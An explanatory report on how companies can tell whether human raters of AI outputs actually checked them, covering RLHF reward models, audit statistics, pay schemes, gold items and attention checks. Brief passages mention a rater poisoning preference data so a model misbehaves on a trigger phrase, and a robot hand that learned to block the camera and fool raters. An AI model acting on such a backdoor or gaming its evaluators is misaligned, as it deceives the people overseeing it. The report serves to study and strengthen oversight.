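# Detecting whether human raters checked the AI outputs they rated

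## Human feedback and what it means to check an output

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write down as a formula, such as whether an answer is helpful. A rater, meaning here anyone who judges model outputs, paid or not, compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices from many thousands of examples, and its predictions guide the training of the first. The method took roughly its present form in 2017, and developers still use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers, found through data work platforms, who select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior.

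All of this assumes that the rater looked at the output. But a choice made after two seconds is recorded the same way as one made after ten minutes of careful reading. The difference is diligence, meaning whether the rater read the output and did the checking the task called for. Diligence is distinct from skill, since a careful rater can still be wrong.

### From a click to a changed model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the screen that Anthropic's raters used. The rater types a message to the model, sees two replies, chooses the more helpful and honest one, and marks how strongly they prefer it. The conversation then continues, and a typical one yields about four comparisons. The researchers discarded choices marked with the weakest preference and counted all the others equally, however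 strong the preference. Other developers do much the same, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their screens may offer five or eight grades of preference, but they usually reduce these to a binary label for training.

Each comparison produces a row of four entries, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write as (x, y₁, y₂, Z) in *How Humans Help LLMs*. The prompt is x, the two answers are y₁ and y₂, and Z is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. A collection of these rows is called preference data. The row doesn't show how long the rater spent or whether they scrolled to the end, so a company that wants this information has to record it separately.

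The developer uses these rows to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the clicks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. If one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates how often the stronger one wins.

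Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the clicks as well as possible. The penalty for each row is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example with scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they pick the lower-scoring one. Picking the lower-scoring answer also pushes the gap between the scores nearly three times as hard (the slope of the penalty is 0.73, against 0.27). So within a single row, a careless click against a good answer affects the scores more than a careful click in its favor.

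The last step changes the language model itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. This produced comparisons quickly, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. After training a reward model on the rankings, the researchers had the language model answer another set of prompts and adjusted it toward answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Only the reward model scored the answers in that final stage, so the language model also learned any habits the reward model had learned from the raters.

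Early work on learning from human feedback already allowed for careless clicks. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Their formula included a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because they reasoned that people slip at some constant rate, however obvious the better clip is. They assumed the 10% figure and used it for every rater. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, which seems reasonable for clips that short but would be much less reassuring for two pages of code.

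### Judgments other than comparisons

Comparisons are the most common kind of human feedback, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also lists demonstrations, numerical ratings, critiques and feedback in ordinary language. In this report, "oversight data" means human judgments, other than preference data, that developers use to train or supervise a model. Harm ratings are one example. The InstructGPT raters gave each output a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content, gave harmful advice or made up facts. Earlier in the project, they also marked whether outputs were "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

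Oversight data also includes corrections, where a rater rewrites a flawed answer, and approvals, where a person allows or blocks an action that an AI agent proposes. Approval can easily become a reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission requests, and that 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their requests.

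### Four levels of checking

"Checking" an answer can mean opening it, reading all of it, comparing it with the prompt, or verifying what it says. An example from Bai and colleagues shows how much the difference matters. A user asks for help understanding how US presidential elections work. One reply is a single line that apologizes for not knowing and suggests the user could Google it. The other, which Anthropic researchers wrote as a trap, is framed as the result of a web search and names a government website. It states that electors choose the president, that each state has as many electors as it has members of the House of Representatives, and that a candidate needs at least 250 of the 270 electors. It ends by blaming this rule for the gridlock in American democracy.

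A rater who only glances at the two replies sees that one has tidy paragraphs and cites an official source, while the other looks like a brush-off. This rater would notice a blank answer or one in the wrong language, but would not notice anything wrong with the first reply, which is the trap, so they would choose it.

An attentive rater who reads to the end can notice two oddities without knowing anything about American politics. The remark about gridlock doesn't follow from what comes before it, and the rule itself is strange, because if a candidate needed 250 of 270 votes to win, hardly any close election would produce a winner.

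Comparing the reply with the prompt reveals a little more. The user asked how the election works, but the reply skips how anyone becomes a candidate and offers an opinion the user didn't ask for. This level of checking matters more when a prompt sets explicit conditions, such as a word limit or a programming language, because a well-written answer can ignore one of them.

A rater can settle the facts only by verifying them. There are 538 electors, a candidate needs 270, and each state's total includes two for its senators. The trap uses the real number 270 in the wrong place, so a rater who half remembers it might well feel reassured. Verifying a program means running the code, and verifying a citation means opening the source.

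Bai and colleagues' reward models scored the trap much higher than the honest apology. The researchers suggest this may be because the models had trained only on AI-written text, and the trap was human-written. Their raters didn't verify much. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect significant fact-checking, and raters often preferred replies containing broken web links, which they could have discovered with one click. Diligence depends on what a task calls for, and this one did not clearly call for opening links, so the raters were not necessarily putting in low effort.

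Some rating tasks ask raters to check the output. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters used online research to label each sentence of an answer as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and they could skip a sentence they couldn't confidently judge. This kind of checking is expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), raters verified claims in AI answers from scratch at about $7.50 per claim, so an answer with six factual claims would cost about $45. People also don't verify everything by habit. In the survey behind *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, while just 14 people said they always did. These are self-reports from users, and paid raters may behave differently, but a buyer who wants verification probably has to ask for it and pay for it.

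### Low effort, lack of skill and honest disagreement

Low effort takes several forms, which leave different traces. The crudest is clicking without looking. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) distinguishes workers who always choose the same option from workers who guess at random, and treats the guessers as harder to detect. A simple count exposes a worker who always picks the left-hand answer, but not one who guesses at random, because the guesser's totals look balanced.

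Other raters look at the outputs but choose by surface cues, which are features such as length, formatting or confident tone that they can judge without checking the content. Lambert discusses biases toward wordy answers and particular formatting, as well as "prefix bias", where the opening of an answer has an outsized influence on the choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, notes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Relying on surface cues is probably the hardest form of low effort to detect from the labels alone, because a rater who always picks the longer answer is consistent, will agree with other hurried raters, and will often be right, since the longer answer is often better.

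A rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The label may be good, but it doesn't record a human judgment. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) described this use of AI as increasingly common among knowledge workers and said it defeats the purpose of human oversight.

Deliberately wrong answers don't fit the list well, because a saboteur may read the outputs more closely than other raters. *Open Problems* describes how a rater could prefer harmful behavior whenever a certain phrase appears, so that the trained model learns to misbehave when it sees that phrase, though the paper calls the feasibility of such attacks unclear. One of the worker types in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) answers easy questions correctly and avoids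 the right answer only on harder ones they could have solved, so easy test questions would not catch them.

Lack of skill is a different problem from not checking, although the two can produce identical labels. In the same 2013 model, an honest worker's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the worker's skill and the task's difficulty. A worker whose skill falls far below every task answers at random, and the paper calls that worker a "spammer", just as it might call someone who never read the question. Better pay or closer supervision might get an idle rater to check, while an unskilled one needs training or easier tasks. Sometimes none of these helps, because the screen leaves out information the rater needs. *Open Problems* describes an experiment in which people judged a robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of toward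 the object, and the raters could not tell the difference.

Raters can also disagree honestly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. All three can read every word, judge competently and still choose differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also revive survey research's idea of a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. A rater who carefully reads two nearly identical greetings may have no preference, in which case their choice is close to random and more care would not improve it.

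One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the same rater would change the label if given more time and a good reason to use it. If so, the problem was effort. If the rater would first need to learn more about the subject, such as chemistry, the problem was skill. If the rater would keep the label even though an equally careful colleague chose a different one, the two disagree.

Raw agreement rates can't show how much of the disagreement between raters comes from carelessness and how much from differences in taste. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced their training data and 77.3% among a second group, even though only the first group had passed a screening test. Two people choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time, so the ratings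 clearly contain some signal.

### Why image labelling is easier to police

When raters label whether photographs contain a cat, the buyer of the labels can mix in photographs with known answers and count the mistakes. Liu and colleagues argue that the quality of preference data is harder to check, partly because there is typically no true label. Raters may legitimately prefer different answers, so a mismatch with an expert doesn't prove an error. Lambert adds that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

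The second reason is that nobody can trace the trained model's quality back to one rater. A company pools labels from many people, often adds AI-generated data, and then evaluates the resulting model on dozens of measures. If the model gets worse at medical questions, the company can't tell which rater, if any, was responsible. The results also come late. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth around $500,000, in which a vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks and the buyer hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. By then a rater may have been working carelessly for a month.

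Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. The buyer pays for effort it cannot see, and that effort is a burden on the person who has to make it. In Liu and colleagues' version, the rater chooses an effort rate, which is the share of items they treat with care, and the company observes only an imperfect signal of it. Liu and colleagues don't assume bad intentions, since tiredness is enough to make raters less careful. Without monitoring, they expect raters to drift toward whatever takes the least work.

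How raters are paid can make this worse. *Open Problems* notes that paying per example gives raters a reason to cut corners. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, a freelancing site where they could easily pay by the hour, than on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they paid by the task. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, though presumably not the temptation to idle. Liu and colleagues observe that hiring experts to inspect the work doesn't fully solve the problem either, because someone then has to assess the experts.

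## What statistical theory says about detecting low effort

Liu and colleagues used a simple model of a careless rater to calculate how many of a rater's labels a company needs to inspect to detect carelessness. Comparing ordinary preference labels with an expert's can take thousands of items per rater, but a few dozen well-chosen items can be enough. The model makes some doubtful assumptions about how careless people behave, and the numbers change a lot without them.

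### A rater who sometimes flips a coin

In the model, a rater judges each item carefully with probability η (eta), the effort rate, and flips a coin the rest of the time. For each pair of answers, p is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first one. The chance that the rater picks the first answer is therefore

$$P(\text{picks } y_1) = \eta p + (1-\eta)\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

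Carelessness moves the probability of each choice toward 50%. If 70% of careful raters would pick the first answer, a rater with an effort rate of 0.8, who guesses the other 20% of the time, picks it 66% of the time. If careful raters split evenly, every rater picks it half the time regardless of effort, so choices on that pair can't be used to measure effort.

Now suppose an expert labels the same pair without seeing the rater's choice, and prefers the first answer with probability $p_e$. The two agree when both pick the first answer or both pick the second. Adding those probabilities gives

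$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + c\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Over a whole audit, the expected agreement is (1 + c̄η)/2, where c̄ is the average of c across the items. c̄ measures how strongly a careful rater and the expert lean toward the same answers. If both are certain of the same answer on every item, c̄ is 1, and agreement ranges from 50% for a rater who flips a coin to 100% for a careful rater. If one of them has no preference on any item, c̄ is 0 and agreement stays at 50%. On items where they lean toward different answers, c is negative, and a more careful rater agrees with the expert less often.

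### How many items an audit needs

Suppose the company wants to distinguish a fully careful rater (η = 1) from one who flips a coin on a fifth of the items (η = 0.8). Suppose also that the expert and a careful rater each prefer the better answer 70% of the time. Then c̄ is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. The careful rater should agree with the expert on 58% of items and the less careful one on 56.4%, a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

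By chance, an agreement rate varies with a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the expected rate and n is the number of items. The company needs about 3,800 items for the gap to equal two standard errors. A rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, Liu and colleagues' illustrative figure, would take nearly four weeks to label that many items, and the expert would have to redo all of them.

Detecting low effort takes far fewer items if they are gold items, which are questions with known answers that look like ordinary tasks. If careful raters get 95% of them right, c̄ rises to 4 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.9, the expected score for low-effort raters is 86%, and about 60 items are enough.

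| What the company compares the label with | Expected match, η = 1 | Expected match, η = 0.8 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert who prefers the better answer 70% of the time | 58% | 56.4% | about 3,800 |
| An expert who always picks the answer most people prefer | 70% | 66% | about 560 |
| The known answer to a gold item | 95% | 86% | about 60 |
| The rater's own earlier answer (δ = 0.1, explained below) | 95% | 86% | about 60 |

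The audit needs so many items largely because the expert sometimes disagrees with the majority of careful people. As the second row shows, an expert who always sided with that majority would cut the number of items needed from 3,800 to 560. A panel of experts voting on each item might come close to 560, but the company would have to pay the whole panel. The number of items grows roughly with 1/c̄², so halving c̄ about quadruples the cost of the audit.

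Two standard errors is also a modest threshold. If a company has 1,000 raters, 900 might be fully careful and 100 might have an effort rate of 0.8. Each answers 60 gold items, and the company flags anyone with fewer than 55 right. It catches about 86 of the 100 but also flags about 71 careful raters by chance, so nearly half of the raters it flags were careful.

The company can't use agreement with an expert to tell low effort from honest disagreement unless it already knows c̄. In the example, the less careful rater agrees with the expert 56.4% of the time. A fully careful rater with slightly different tastes, who picks the expert's usual favorite 66% of the time instead of 70%, has the same expected agreement. Gold items mostly avoid this problem because they have a right answer, but low effort on them can still be confused with lack of knowledge. A diligent rater who knows enough to get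 86% of them right looks the same as a more knowledgeable one who flips a coin on a fifth of them.

### Asking the same rater twice

Liu and colleagues propose a self-consistency test, in which the company puts some items in front of the rater a second time and counts how often the two answers match. Survey designers have long used the same trick. Someone flipping a coin matches their earlier answer half the time. A careful rater matches it with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ (delta) is the chance that even a careful rater is in effect guessing. Putting the two cases together gives

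$$P(\text{same answer}) = (1-\eta)\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(1 - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With δ = 0.1, a careful rater repeats 95% of their answers and the less careful one repeats 86%. These are the same figures as for the gold items, so about 60 duplicates are enough. The company doesn't need an expert or a right answer, and the check doesn't penalize raters for unusual tastes.

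The company can also solve the formula for the effort rate, which gives an estimate of (2A − 1)/(1 − δ), where A is the share of matching answers. A rater who repeats 54 of 60 answers gets an estimate of 0.89 with a standard error of about 0.09, so their true effort rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1. This estimate is still much better than one from the expert audit with c̄ = 0.16, where an error of one percentage point in the agreement rate shifts the estimated effort rate by 12.5 points.

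All of this depends on δ being small, as Liu and colleagues think it should be for a committed rater. For example, careful raters might choose the better answer in a pair 70% of the time. If this is because 70% of them always choose it and the rest never do, each rater is perfectly consistent and δ is 0. But if each rater chooses it 70% of the time, two careful answers from the same rater match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Then δ is 0.84, and duplicates are exactly as weak as the expert audit. The test therefore works well only if most disagreement comes from stable differences between raters rather than from raters changing their own answers, and only measurements of real raters can show which is more common.

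The formula also assumes that a rater who was careful the first time will be careful the second time. If care instead varies independently between viewings, η² replaces η, because the rater has to be careful both times for the answers to match more often than chance. Someone with an effort rate of 0.8 would then match 79% of their earlier answers instead of 86%, and the company would wrongly estimate their effort at 0.64. Memory makes the estimate too high, because a rater who recognizes the item can repeat the first answer without reading anything, even if that answer was a random guess.

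### A floor on expert audits

The example with 3,800 items assumes one particular kind of expert. Liu and colleagues also calculated a floor that applies to any way of judging a sample of labels, however clever. An audit can make two mistakes, failing a rater who works hard enough and passing one who doesn't. If the two effort rates are η₀ and η₁, the rates of these two mistakes must add up to at least

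$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-nD}$$

where D is the average evidence that one label provides for telling η₀ from η₁ (in technical terms, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the labels expected at each effort rate). The floor is generous to the auditor, who is allowed to know exactly what share of careful people would prefer each answer.

They computed this floor for four public preference datasets. For PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the company would need between 100 and 500 audited items per rater to bring the combined error down to a reasonable level. It would need far fewer for Skywork, a curated collection, because one answer is clearly better in most of its pairs. Most pairs in the other three datasets are close. For example, one HelpSteer prompt asks for the history of the bed, and a careful rater could pick either answer because both start with simple platforms, move on to medieval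 canopies and end with modern adjustable beds.

By the formula, with the same effort rates of 0.8 and 1, the company needs at least 430 items for the floor to drop to 10% if careful raters favor one answer 70% of the time on every pair. If they favor it 95% of the time, the company needs 28.

These datasets contain real prompts and answers, but nobody audited any raters. The researchers needed a preference probability for every pair, and most came from AI. GPT-4 had scored the UltraFeedback answers, and preference models supplied the figures for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, after an adjustment to correct overconfidence. Only the HelpSteer scores came from people. The model used for Skywork came from the same project as the dataset, which could make the preferences look clearer than people would find them. The range of 100 to 500 should be treated as a rough estimate, and real audits would need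 more because no expert knows the true probabilities.

Liu and colleagues also simulated the self-consistency test, with 10,000 trials for each setting. Its error was below the floor for expert audits over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where close calls make an expert's opinion least useful. The error can be below that floor because the duplicates supply second answers that the expert audit never collects. But the simulated raters behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the result can't show that the test works on people.

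### Paying for effort that nobody can see

A company can also base pay on test results, which gives the rater a reason to respond to the test. Economists compare such schemes with an ideal case in which the company sees the rater's effort directly and pays just enough to make the job worth taking. When pay depends on a test, a careful rater will sometimes score badly by chance. Most people dislike that risk, so the company has to pay extra to cover it. Economists try to measure this extra cost.

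The loss disappears if raters don't dislike risk. A rater who cared only about average pay would accept a gamble on a single test item if the stakes were high enough. The stakes have to rise as the test gets weaker. Pay must respond more than five times as steeply to the score for an expert audit with c̄ = 0.16 as for gold items with c̄ = 0.9.

The two common designs are a bonus contract, which pays a fixed bonus to anyone who reaches a pass mark, and a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the score. The bonus contract is weaker when raters know the pass mark. A rater far above it is almost certain to pass, and slightly less effort barely changes that, so they ease off until they are close enough to the mark for the risk of failing to matter. Adding test items makes this worse in one respect, because a more accurate test lets the rater stay closer to the mark.

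Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, worked through a case simple enough to calculate by hand. Each test item gives a score that averages θ, the quality the rater has chosen, with a standard deviation of 1. The company pays a bonus W if the average over n items reaches the pass mark τ. If the rater raises their quality slightly, their expected bonus rises at the rate

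$$W\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\; e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2}$$

This gain follows a bell curve centered on the pass mark, and the curve gets taller and narrower as n grows. The rater keeps lowering θ until the gain is only just worth the extra effort. Suppose the bonus is worth as much to the rater as the effort of raising their quality by one point. With 100 test items, they settle 0.17 points above the pass mark and miss the bonus 4.8% of the time. With 1,000 items, the figures are 0.07 points and 1.2%, and with 10,000 items they are 0.03 points and 0.3%.

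Ordinary hypothesis testing gives much better odds because the quantity being measured stays fixed. If the rater had stayed 0.17 points above the mark, 1,000 items would have cut their chance of missing the bonus to less than one in ten million. Statisticians call this exponential convergence. Most of this advantage disappears when the rater adjusts to the test, and the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). The company can still get the quality it wants by setting the pass mark just below that quality, but it has to keep paying for the risk that the rater fails through bad luck.

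Linear pay doesn't jump at any score, so an extra correct answer is worth the same to every rater and nobody gains by staying near a particular score. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss under linear pay shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of test items, and that no contract can improve on that rate. Going from 100 test items to 400 cuts the loss under linear pay to about a quarter of its original size, but cuts the loss under a bonus only to a bit under half.

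Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, had reached the opposite ranking. In their model, where workers can choose only from a fixed list of effort levels, the bonus contract's loss shrinks exponentially and linear pay does much worse. Suppose a rater must choose between η = 1 and η = 0.8, and the company pays a bonus for getting 174 of 200 gold items right, or 87%. A careful rater fails less than once in 100,000 attempts. The less careful one passes almost 40% of the time, but if the bonus is big enough, the roughly 60% chance of losing it still deters low effort. That is why Frick and colleagues recommend a lenient pass mark. They also cite a survey of firms that pay bonuses, in which the most common answer was that at least three-quarters of workers receive them.

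If the rater can choose any effort rate, the same scheme stops working. With η = 0.9 they would still pass about 96% of the time, so full effort gains them very little. Liu and colleagues reconcile the two results by showing that restricting the rater to a few effort levels makes the loss shrink faster, but toward a worse ideal, because the best effort level usually falls between the allowed ones. Which assumption suits real raters probably depends on how they cut corners. A person can skim slightly more each week, while pasting everything into a chatbot is closer to an all-or-nothing choice.

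*Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) gives another argument for bonuses. In its model, a company buys evidence at a constant price per observation and decides as it goes when to stop. The cheapest policy is to keep checking until the evidence reaches one of two thresholds, clearly good or clearly bad. Checking can then end in only two ways, and the best contract is a single bonus. A company that can add gold items to the queue of a rater it doubts is in roughly this position, whereas Liu and colleagues fix the number of items in advance.

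The choice between contracts may matter less than the quality of the test. In one numerical example from Liu and colleagues, with δ = 0.02 and linear pay, the loss with 100 duplicates is about 0.04% of the company's net benefit in the ideal case. If an expert audit at c̄ = 0.16 replaces the duplicates, the same formulas give a loss of about 10%.

### When the AI is usually right

The calculations so far apply to raters who compare two answers. Other raters review a single AI output and correct it if it is wrong. Paying these raters for effort is harder when the AI is accurate. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability ε, and the rater catches each error with probability q. The final answer is right with probability 1 − ε(1 − q). If ε is 1%, a rater who approves everything unread scores 99%, and a perfect reviewer scores 100%.

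Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if a company pays raters only for accuracy and wants to keep their effort above a fixed level, the payment must grow without limit as AI errors become rarer. For a rater who doesn't mind risk and whose pay is proportional to accuracy, the payment grows at least as fast as 1/ε. More elaborate accuracy-based schemes might slow the growth, but they can't stop it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes the same problem, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named the human-AI contracting paradox.

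Randomly chosen gold items don't solve this, because the AI will already have answered most of them correctly. Yin and colleagues instead have the company plant errors in a known share of the items and pay a bonus for each planted error the rater corrects. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the company plants, not on the AI's own error rate.

In a simple version of their model, a rater who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches each error with probability e and bears a cost of e²/2 per item. To get the rater to catch half of all errors, a company paying for correct answers has to offer 5 units per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 units when it is wrong 1% of the time. If the company instead plants errors in 5% of items and pays 10 units for each one the rater corrects, the rater makes the same effort and the company pays an average of 0.25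 units per item, whatever the AI's error rate.

Planting errors only works if raters can't tell them from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output in ways that resemble its natural mistakes, or reusing old mistakes that people have already corrected. Old mistakes are more realistic, but a very accurate AI leaves few to reuse. A rater who learns to look for one kind of planted error could also still miss the kinds the company didn't think of.

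### When carelessness isn't a coin flip

A rater who always picks the longer answer would repeat all of their earlier choices, so the self-consistency test would rank them above the careful rater in the example, who repeats 95%. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer would also get a perfect score. The company can expose this rater by swapping the two answers the second time, but that doesn't expose the one who picks by length.

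Gold items can catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, but only if the longer answer is often wrong. If it is right in 95% of the gold items, the rater scores the same as a fully careful person. If it is right in half of them, the rater scores 50%, the same as someone flipping a coin. So a company worried about raters relying on surface cues should balance its gold items by length, and probably by formatting and confidence of tone.

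This is in tension with how Liu, Cai and colleagues choose gold items. They want questions that have a near-certain answer and look just like the rest of the work, and they recommend using a few tens of them, or up to a hundred. They find these by taking the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label in more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. The results of a small experiment with paid raters on the site Prolific also favored these items over plain attention checks. But reward models learn surface cues from raters, so the pairs on which they are most confident may include many where the longer or tidier answer wins. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts screen the list afterwards, and those experts would need to look for such pairs.

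Effort also varies from item to item, but the model uses a single effort rate for each rater. Liu and colleagues call this a simplified case, and it can badly distort an expert audit. Suppose half the items are clear (c = 0.9) and half are close (c = 0.1), so that c̄ is 0.5. A rater who takes care only on the clear items and one who takes care only on the close items both have a true effort rate of 0.5, but the formula gives 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Gold items with near-certain answers all come from the clear half, so the first rater would pass as fully careful.

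Liu, Cai and colleagues describe an alternative to modeling careless raters as choosing at random. In this model, which is based on the Bradley-Terry formula, low effort shrinks the difference that the rater perceives between the two answers. A rater with an effort level of 0.8 treats a reward gap of 3 as if it were 2.4. This seems closer to skimming, since a skimmer still notices when one answer is terrible and mostly makes mistakes on closer pairs.

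The two kinds of carelessness are best detected with different gold items. Careful raters get a very easy item, one with a reward gap of 6, right 99.8% of the time. A rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the items gets it right about 90% of the time, so the company needs only 37 such items to tell them from a careful rater at two standard errors. The skimmer gets it right 99.2% of the time, so the company needs about 1,000. With harder items that have a gap of 3, about 240 are enough to detect the skimmer. A company that doesn't know which kind of carelessness to expect would do better to mix easy and moderately hard gold items.

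## Experiments with attention checks and gold items

The gold items in these calculations always had a right answer and always looked like ordinary work. Real gold items are harder to make, so many survey researchers and companies also use attention checks, which test only whether a person is reading, usually by telling them which option to pick. Attention checks take almost no effort to write, but in a very large test by the Pew Research Center, most of the respondents who should have failed the check passed it.

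### Building and scoring a check

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. To make an attention check, a company takes two correct replies and adds to the question a line that asks the rater to choose Response 2. A rater who chooses Response 1 fails the check.

To make a gold item, the company leaves out the instruction and puts an error in one of the replies. Response 1 gives the right time, 16:15. Response 2 is just as friendly and about as long, but it treats 95 minutes as an hour and a quarter and gives 15:55. The rater has to check the arithmetic to know which reply is better. The arithmetic should be easy, because a hard sum would test skill as well as diligence.

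With both attention checks and gold items, the company counts how many planted questions each rater gets right and compares the result with a pass mark. Attention checks usually come one or two to a session, so a rater can fail by making a single mistake. Gold items can continue through the whole job and give a running score.

Survey researchers have used attention checks for years. In *Instructional Manipulation Checks*, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) hid an instruction in a block of text above an ordinary-looking question about sports. It told participants to ignore the question and click on the page's title, so anyone who answered the question had probably skipped the text. An early crowdsourcing example is a 2010 system by John Le and colleagues, described in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues,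 2021). Workers judged relevance, with one gold item for every four questions, and got feedback on the gold items. If their accuracy fell too low, the system warned them to reread the instructions, and it later blocked those who kept making mistakes.

Feedback of this kind can improve the work as well as measure it. Hettiachchi and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk draw boxes around every face in photographs that contained up to 14 faces. They tried paying more for crowded photographs, paying bonuses afterwards, splitting up the task and having workers refine each other's boxes. None of these helped, but gold items with feedback did. The best version tested workers at the start and throughout, and attached warnings and bonuses to the results. Its boxes were 7.5% more accurate than those drawn without gold items. Feedback is riskier for preference data. Hettiachchi and colleagues note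 that the examples chosen for training can bias workers, and a rater who keeps seeing the company's preferred answers may start to copy its preferences.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, list the properties of a good set of gold items. The answers should be objective and spread evenly across the options, the items should look like the rest of the work, and a worker should rarely or never see the same item twice. The set should also be small, since experts usually have to write the answers and workers get paid for labels that add nothing to the data. Keeping the set small conflicts with the other aims, which causes much of the trouble with gold items.

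### Pew's test of an attention check

For *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), Pew put an attention check in an online survey of 62,639 people, and only 1.4% failed it.

Pew also counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, had an internet address outside the United States, gave several written answers unrelated to the questions, or answered favorably whenever asked whether they approved of something. Of these respondents, 84% had passed the attention check.

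The bogus respondents failed the check more than ten times as often as respondents overall, so failing was still a meaningful sign. But a researcher who relied on the check would have kept about five out of six bogus respondents. This isn't very surprising, since people who repeatedly take surveys for money have good reason to look out for attention checks, and passing one takes a few seconds of reading.

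The 84% figure doesn't apply directly to careless raters. Two of Pew's signs, repeat entries and foreign addresses, suggest dishonesty more than a failure to read, and a person who lied about living in the United States may have read every word. The result does show that a person can pass an attention check and still give worthless answers to everything else.

### Gold items against instructed checks

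Liu, Cai and colleagues asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer reply in each of nine pairs of chatbot replies. Two of the pairs were checks. For 45 people, these were gold items, the two pairs for which a reward model gave the better reply the highest probability (above 0.9999). The other 45 people saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone earned £1, plus £0.50 for getting the checks right.

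The researchers then looked at the seven ordinary pairs and counted how often each person agreed with the label already in the dataset.

| Type of check | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Gold items separated better raters from worse ones more sharply than instructed checks did, as Liu, Cai and colleagues expected, but the advantage was small. Each person rated seven ordinary pairs, so a difference of 4.1 points is less than a third of one answer. By a rough calculation, the standard error of that difference would be about five points even if half the people in each group had failed. The result is therefore consistent with gold items working better, but doesn't establish that they do.

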